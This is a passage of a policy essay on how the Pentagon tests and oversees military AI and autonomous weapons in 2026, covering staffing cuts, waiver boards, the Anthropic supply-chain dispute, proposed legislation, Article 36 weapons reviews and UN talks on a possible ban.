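In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff roughly in half within seven days, War on the Rocks reports. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

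The armed services must still test their autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not the office oversees them. But when the office drops a programme, the service that wants the weapon has more say over whether the tests were good enough. The cut could do real harm if the services are less strict than the office. One reason to suspect they are is that the Osprey's managers left out 70 of 103 planned tests to meet a schedule.

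AI adds to the remaining testers' work, because commercial models change every few months and each version can fail in new ways. Hegseth's rule that new models reach units within 30 days of public release leaves testers less time to find these failures.

Suppose the full office needs six weeks to test a model, and the supplier releases a new one every ten weeks. Each model enters use about four weeks after its release and stays in use until the next one replaces it. With a full staff, units use each model for two weeks before the test results arrive. With half the staff, a test takes 12 weeks:

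- Units use the first model for eight of its ten weeks before the results arrive.
- The results for the second model arrive on the day the third replaces it.
- The results for the third arrive two weeks after units have stopped using it.

The office could keep up by testing every other model, but then units would use half the models without any independent test.

### Tenets that teams need not follow

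In 2021, the Pentagon's leaders set out six tenets for building AI responsibly in a memorandum, not a formal instruction. The tenets stress oversight across the department, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 on how well teams follow the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which carries National Public Radio's coverage, gives the main findings.

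The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten projects included systems that identify targets, process surveillance data or support tactical decisions.

- Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
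- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

Identifying risks is partly a good sign, because a team that finds them before fielding a system can still act on them. The answers about requirements are more worrying. Testers judge a finished system against its requirements, the written list of what it must do. If that list doesn't mention monitoring, a system that nobody can monitor could still pass.

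Ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 12% and 74%. The officials were also describing their own projects, so they had some reason to give favourable answers.

The officials said that better access to people who know the guidelines would help. The group responsible for teaching the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, the month the war with Iran began. The GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. According to War on the Rocks, the responsible AI office began to build clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a buyout scheme and an order to return to the office.

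The GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the understaffing and set out more clearly what the office in charge of AI oversight must do. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

### Orders that treat delay as the danger

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly under the head of research. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with contracting, hiring and permission to connect software to military networks.

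Directive 3000.09 isn't a statute, so the board could in principle claim the power to waive it. But Hegseth didn't mention the directive, under which the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. He did tell officials to align existing AI policy guidance with his strategy.

The strategy could also weaken the senior review without anyone waiving it. The directive defines fielding as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", and Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation" with AI. A unit that called its use of a weapon an experiment might indefinitely postpone the review that comes before fielding.

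Hegseth asked for regular reports on how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not for figures on errors or civilian harm. Managers who want more money therefore have a reason to show that their systems are quickly deployed and widely used, and less reason to look for the systems' mistakes.

Trump's June memorandum gives more attention to safety, according to War on the Rocks. It makes assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars. It also directs officials to create standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts. But it does not make any particular office responsible for assurance or provide money for it, and it requires officials to deploy new models within a month.

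The Pentagon's counter-drone guidance goes further in treating delay as a risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. The corrected copy dates from 5 November 2026. Its rules apply to counter-drone weapons whether or not they use AI, and lawyers must still review the weapons. The rules respond to the threat from unauthorised drones, which have repeatedly flown over American bases.

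But the reporting rule makes refusals look worse than approvals. Suppose an official receives 100 requests, five of which would lead to a serious accident if approved. The official has doubts about 20 requests, including four of those five, and refuses them. The task force now has 20 reports of a "risk of inaction". Sixteen of the refused requests would have caused no serious accident. The other four would have, but because they were refused, the accidents never happened, so none of the 20 reports makes the official look careful. If the official had approved everything, the task force would have had no reports until the accidents happened.

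Officials could correct this by also recording the reasons for approvals and reviewing them after an accident. The January strategy similarly requires officials who deny the AI office's requests for data to justify the denial within seven days, but doesn't require those who grant the requests to explain why.

### The case against the old approvals

The Pentagon has a good argument that many of its approvals had become too slow to be useful. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth complained of "committee cycles measured in months and years". War on the Rocks, which criticises much of what followed, agrees that many of the rules should have been removed long ago.

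Getting permission to run software on a military network can take 12 to 18 months, and accrediting a computing facility for classified work can take more than two years. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, a model approved after 15 months is already five releases old. Even if the review was thorough, the unit gets either no tool or an outdated one, which may make more mistakes than the current model.

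Removing rules has not been enough to speed up the Pentagon's AI projects. Hegseth's strategy called for first demonstrations of seven priority projects within six months. The Pentagon missed that July deadline and has not said how the projects are going, according to War on the Rocks. According to the same article, the board's waivers cannot solve the problem because the Pentagon also lacks engineers, computing power, usable data and its own means of evaluating models. It relies heavily on test scores supplied by the companies that sell the models.

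Testing can also speed up adoption. Operators who don't know how a model fails may come to distrust it and stop using it, and commanders are more willing to field a system that has passed a test they believe in. If the Pentagon skips a test to save a month and units then ignore the system, it may lose more time than it saved.

### Limits set by a supplier

A company that builds a model knows a good deal about the model's weaknesses and can refuse to sell it for tasks it handles badly. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over such limits went to court. The main facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

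American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and have had a special government version since March 2025. The Pentagon's terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the Pentagon used it. The limits did not prevent officers from using Claude in Maven to rank targets for people to approve.

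In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

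Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could endanger national security systems, or to use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the limits. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

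Part of the department's argument is that if a company can forbid a lawful use, an unelected private firm decides how a country may fight. A commander might also find out mid-campaign that a contract prohibits the next step. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

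Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In its view, training a model to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive acts, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. She warned that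 the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the dispute. The judges weighed one company's financial loss against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

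On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, arguing that no firm can promise to develop its products safely if the Pentagon can impose such a designation over any safeguard it dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

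Whatever the courts decide, limits set by one supplier are a weak safeguard when the military can use others. War on the Rocks reports that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose advanced models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Trump's June memorandum also requires officials to end contracts with companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

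The parties disagreed about who should decide, and about whether Claude was reliable enough. The Pentagon has the better claim to decide, since Congress and voters can hold it to account. Its claim would be stronger if it could check the reliability of Claude or a rival's model itself. An independent testing office with enough staff could test a model on decoys, civilian vehicles and jammed links, then publish or at least record the results. Without such an office, the developer may be the only party with good evidence that a use is unsafe, and it now has a commercial reason to keep quiet.

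### Rules that a board cannot waive

Because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements outside statute, critics of the recent changes have turned to Congress. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence authorisation act that would write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law, Liang reports. The bill would also set criteria for testing and require systems to:

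- let people supervise and stop them
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The bill would require the testing office to ensure that AI systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It would create a repository to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Its sponsors support military AI and urge the Pentagon to use it as much as possible.

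The House version is weaker. It would tell the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let it decide more of the details.

The two chambers had not agreed on a final text by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects them to settle it together with defence spending. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill the Senate committee based its AI provisions on, is then in line to chair that committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

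A statute would keep the board from waiving the review, but the deputy secretary could still waive it if Congress copied the directive's exception into law. The rule would also be hard to enforce. Anthropic could sue because it was losing business, but a skipped test might harm a driver in another country, who has little chance of getting a case into an American court. So Congress would mostly have to enforce the rule itself, through hearings and budgets.

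It could also limit how long a waiver lasts. Suppose the deputy secretary grants one waiver a month during a three-year war. If the waivers never expire, the Pentagon ends the war with 36 weapons that have not gone through senior review. If each lapses after 90 days unless the reviewers approve the weapon, only about three are open at any time, and the reviewers have one case a month to finish. Commanders still get the weapon on the day they need it. Renewals could easily become routine, so the law would have to require new evidence for each one and a signature from someone other than the official who asked for the waiver.

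Reviewers can insist on evidence only if someone has the staff to produce it. The Senate bill would give the testing office more work just as the Pentagon proposes to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Congress could use the same law to set a minimum number of testers, or to reserve a fixed share of the Pentagon's AI spending for them so that their funding grows with the number of systems.

Retesting after every update takes less work than it sounds. Directive 3000.09 already requires it for changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing, with automated tools wherever feasible. The office could keep, say, 3,000 pictures of vehicles it has already identified and run every new version of a recogniser on them overnight. Suppose the old version gets 150 wrong. The new one corrects 60 of those but makes 48 new mistakes, so it gets 138 wrong and its error rate falls from 5% to 4.6%.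 The supplier would report an improvement, but if 40 of the 48 new mistakes involve civilian vans that the old version recognised, the office should hold the update back, at least for use near towns.

Running the test overnight takes little effort, but collecting, labelling and updating the pictures takes a lot. Testers also have to keep the pictures from suppliers, who could otherwise train their models on them.

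## Weapons law and the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons

No government can release its forces from the law of armed conflict because a war is going badly, whereas a deputy secretary of defence can waive a Pentagon directive and Congress can repeal a statute. The Geneva Conventions require states to respect that law "in all circumstances", whatever the enemy does. The law has no explicit rule about opaque AI, so any limit on such AI has to come from rules that lawyers wrote with shells and bombs in mind.

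### The review before first use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party to review new weapons. While studying, developing or acquiring a weapon, a state must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article makes no exception for emergencies, but it does not set a method or minimum length for the review. The reviewers normally work for the government that wants the weapon, and the state need not show anyone the result.

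The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. Lawyers disagree about whether states outside it must formally review their weapons, according to *Algorithmic fog of war*. These states still break the law if they use an inherently indiscriminate weapon, so they have good reason to check anyway. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Reviewers ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering. A robot that fires poisoned darts would fail this test, but the same robot might pass if it fired ordinary bullets. Reviewers also ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific military target or control its effects. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because it could not hit specific targets in Zagreb. The same rocket might have been lawful against a large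 army camp far from any town, so reviews depend on the intended use. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes for the Lieber Institute that reviewers need not consider uses the state doesn't intend, but that the state needs new legal advice if the intended use changes.

Learned models are difficult to review this way because both the weapon and its use change. Reviewers who started over after every update would fall behind, as a short-staffed testing office does with new models.

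States could review only the important updates. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, called for a review of changes with "a significant impact" on how a weapon chooses targets or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted the word "significant" removed. If the word stayed, an update like the one described earlier could escape review. That update lowered the total error rate but misread civilian vans that the old version had recognised, so a reviewer who looked only at the total would call the change minor.

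A more practical method builds on the conditional approvals that Kwik and van Engers describe, in which reviewers pass a weapon with instructions on when and how to use it. Instead of approving a single version, reviewers could approve any version that passes a fixed test, for use under set conditions, such as only against vehicles, in daylight and in open country. An update that passed the test would need no new legal opinion, but using the weapon over a town would. Lawyers would do most of the slow work before the war, and commanders would know in advance what the approval doesn't cover.

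Even a careful review leaves some doubt. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of what can make an AI system fail, including hacking and corrupted software, and to check that the system reliably warns its operator when something is wrong. But computer scientists cited by Kwik and van Engers say nobody can list every situation in which a system may fail at a complex task.

### The case that fully opaque weapons are unlawful

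Kwik and van Engers base their legal argument on what the law requires people to do before, during and after an attack:

1. Before a force uses a weapon, it needs good grounds to expect that people can direct the weapon at military targets.
2. The attacker must forecast the civilian harm and weigh it against the expected military advantage.
3. The attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.
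4. If a violation occurs, the state must find out why, prevent a repetition and hold the people responsible to account.
5. A fully opaque weapon makes these duties difficult or impossible to fulfil.

Therefore a state that uses such a weapon may be breaking the law.

The second step depends on the wording of the protocol, which forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the advantage "anticipated". An artillery officer makes that forecast from the wind, the distance and the size of the blast. An officer using a learned system also has to know how that system reacts to crowded streets, other vehicles and enemy decoys.

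Kwik and van Engers say a commander needs a reasonable grasp of how an AI system will behave in the situation at hand. They don't expect commanders to trace a neural network's calculations, because few have the skill and none have the time in battle. They want designers to make systems interpretable during development, when testers can still find weaknesses and warn users about them.

Their fourth step is that it is hard to convict anyone for what a weapon does if nobody could have foreseen it. The International Criminal Court generally convicts people only if they meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. In a civilian case, an American court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, a trader whose software manipulated markets with fake orders, and relied heavily on testimony that he had asked programmers for that function. A conviction would have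 been much less likely if he had told a learning program only to maximise profit and it had discovered the trick itself. Kwik and van Engers conclude that opacity can protect users and designers by keeping them ignorant.

The argument covers only physical weapons whose workings are completely opaque. Most real systems are partly opaque, and the argument does not cover software that merely advises on tactical decisions, such as the system that recommended the truck.

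### Test results and reasonable belief

One objection is that the law judges an attack by what the attacker reasonably believed and what the weapon did, regardless of what happened inside it. A gunner, for example, doesn't have to explain the chemistry of an explosive. Kwik and van Engers accept part of this objection. The law does not punish people who acted reasonably and in good faith but turned out to be wrong, and a single malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful.

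The reply weakens the fifth step of their argument, because recent tests in similar terrain can let a commander predict how many mistakes an opaque system will make.

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that this is not enough. A US Navy handbook tells people in combat to make an "honest determination" from all the available facts about whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. Sullivan thinks a commander can hardly make that determination without knowing the basis for the machine's output. He also quotes Germany's view that "no abstract calculations" are possible when judging military advantage.

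Tests can measure an AI system's accuracy only on questions whose answers testers can check. Testers can park launchers and other vehicles on a range and count how often the system misidentifies them. They can't do the same for proportionality, because there is no set of attacks with agreed labels of "excessive" and "not excessive" to compare the system's answers with. A high test score can therefore support a commander's belief that a vehicle is a launcher, but it can't replace the commander's judgement about whether destroying the launcher justifies the risk to people nearby.

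Boothby also worries that a system may score well on tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He leaves open whether good results are enough. He expects states to treat trust in AI as a matter of degree and suggests that they set different thresholds for different uses. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a trust level of ten, and other uses of force a high or very high level.

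He proposes no error rate, and neither do Kwik and van Engers, who cite the view that a weapon is unlawful if there is "more than a remote possibility" that it will behave unforeseeably. A one-in-1,000 chance might seem remote for one flight, but a force that flies 10,000 times should expect ten such failures.

Boothby also expects a state fighting for its survival to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. But it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A government in that position could cite the opinion, although it concerned only nuclear weapons.

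The law is firmer about ordinary urgency. A lack of time can excuse an officer for omitting a check that was not feasible, but it doesn't permit an attack with a weapon that nobody can direct at a military target. Kwik and van Engers's argument is therefore strongest against using an opaque weapon in conditions where it hasn't been tested, and considerably weaker once relevant tests exist.

### The Red Cross proposal

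Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that people design or use in such a way that they cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain the effects. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons covers the way a force uses a weapon as well as its design, so the same weapon could pass in one place and fail in another:

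| Weapon and use | What the user can foresee | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Radar-seeking drone, 20 minutes over a mapped air base | Which radars it may attack and what is near them | Lawful |
| Same drone, six hours over a coast with civilian ports | Only the type of signal that will trigger it | Banned |
| Opaque launcher recogniser on an autonomous drone, over desert like its test area | Roughly how many vehicles it will wrongly attack | Depends on the meaning of "explain" |
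| Same drone over a city where nobody has tested it | Very little | Banned |

Reviewers could test a weapon's predictability by asking operators to forecast what it will do. Suppose a force flies a drone with a dummy warhead 30 times over a practice town containing known vehicles, and trained operators mark beforehand which ones it will attack. The drone wrongly attacks 12 vans. If the operators marked 11 of them, because the drone always mistakes long roof racks for launch rails, it is unreliable but predictable, and a commander can keep it away from such vans. If they marked only one, it is also unpredictable, and a commander cannot plan around its mistakes.

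The requirement to explain is harder to apply because the word "sufficiently" leaves states to decide how much explanation is enough. Requiring the reasons for each choice of target would rule out any autonomous weapon that selects targets with a deep network. Many such weapons could pass if investigators only had to be able to replay a stored picture with details changed and find out which details affected the choice.

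The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why the organization wants other limits besides a ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. It would also let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An army may use a civilian bus to move troops in the morning and return it to civilian use by noon, and a weapon launched in between might not detect the change. These rules are easier to enforce than a test of predictability, because an inspector can often tell from the target list whether a weapon complies.

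### What the experts agreed in September

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts met for 30 days to write "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result will be binding.

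The December 2025 draft forbade the use of lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It did not use the word "predictability". A July 2026 draft kept the ban and added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC supported both because together they would put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

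Some delegations objected that several of these terms have no agreed meaning in the law of armed conflict. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, therefore revised the text the day before adoption. In the transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he says that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new wording asks states to ensure only that a weapon can be understood. The change matters in a hurried war because a manual that no commander has had time to read could satisfy the new wording, whereas the old wording implied that someone had read it.

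The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. When in den Bosch presented it the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that it defines the weapons, includes prohibitions, and requires control and human judgement. He said it also requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He did not mention predictability or explainability, though his short summary may have left them out.

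Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs from the agreed text at the last minute. France listed several matters that the experts still had to settle, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings. Frequent updates raise both questions. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated hours before the adoption that the text creates no new legal duties and that each state will conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

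### Two more years of talks

Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the review conference in November gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The conference could have ordered negotiations on a treaty instead. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

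Support for a treaty is broad but uneven. In October, 163 states backed a non-binding resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. Midway through the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots reported a lower count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Austria wants a treaty because it fears that differing national interpretations will undermine the law. South Africa and Switzerland also pressed for negotiations, and Panama doubted the value of repeating ten years of discussion. South Africa warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because the convention brings together states with very different military power. States went outside the convention in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, in a treaty that the United States, Russia and China never joined.

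The United States holds that existing law is enough. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) lists its three recurring arguments:

- The law already requires human judgement in the three duties in attack.
- Fixed standards of control would handicap a force against enemies who ignore them.
- Commanders, operators and designers remain accountable in any case.

In March, American delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". They argue that a defensive system under attack by drones may need less human input than a loitering weapon over a city. In September they joined the consensus and asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply.

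Russia went further, telling the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It wants the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

If existing law already forbids attacks with unforeseeable effects, a treaty that repeats the ban shouldn't restrict a law-abiding force much further. The American objection is more persuasive against detailed rules on control, which could slow a ship's defences, than against the ban itself. The law of armed conflict already binds forces whose enemies break it, though it is reasonable to fear that an enemy will cheat, because outsiders can't see a change in software. A treaty would mainly add shared definitions, and perhaps common tests, to a duty that each state now interprets for itself.

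### Software that only recommends

All these talks concern autonomous weapons. In den Bosch told delegates that the experts' definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A force could not escape the rules by calling a weapon defensive. But Maven and the software that proposed attacking the truck are not covered, because a person approves each strike, even if only after a brief look.

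The rules would apparently not cover a drone ordered to attack a particular column that officers have identified, but they would cover one ordered to attack any launcher in a district. A force can therefore avoid the rules by keeping an officer in the process to click "accept".

Voluntary statements cover more of the software. The United States and other countries adopted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. It commits them to using auditable data sources, design procedures and documentation. Sullivan points out that it doesn't mention explainability, so it covers how developers build a model but not why the model gives a particular answer. REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, has also produced voluntary documents. None of these is legally binding, so a government can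 abandon its promises in a war without breaking the law.

The officer at the headquarters still has to obey the law of armed conflict. If the unit's records show that only a third of the software's flags are correct, an officer who orders a strike based only on a flag can hardly claim a reasonable belief that the truck is a launcher. An officer in a unit that keeps no such records has a better excuse, although under the law attackers are expected to take account of what they should have known. States could remove that excuse by extending weapons reviews to targeting software, as Boothby assumes they will, and by requiring each unit to record how often the software's recommendations are wrong.
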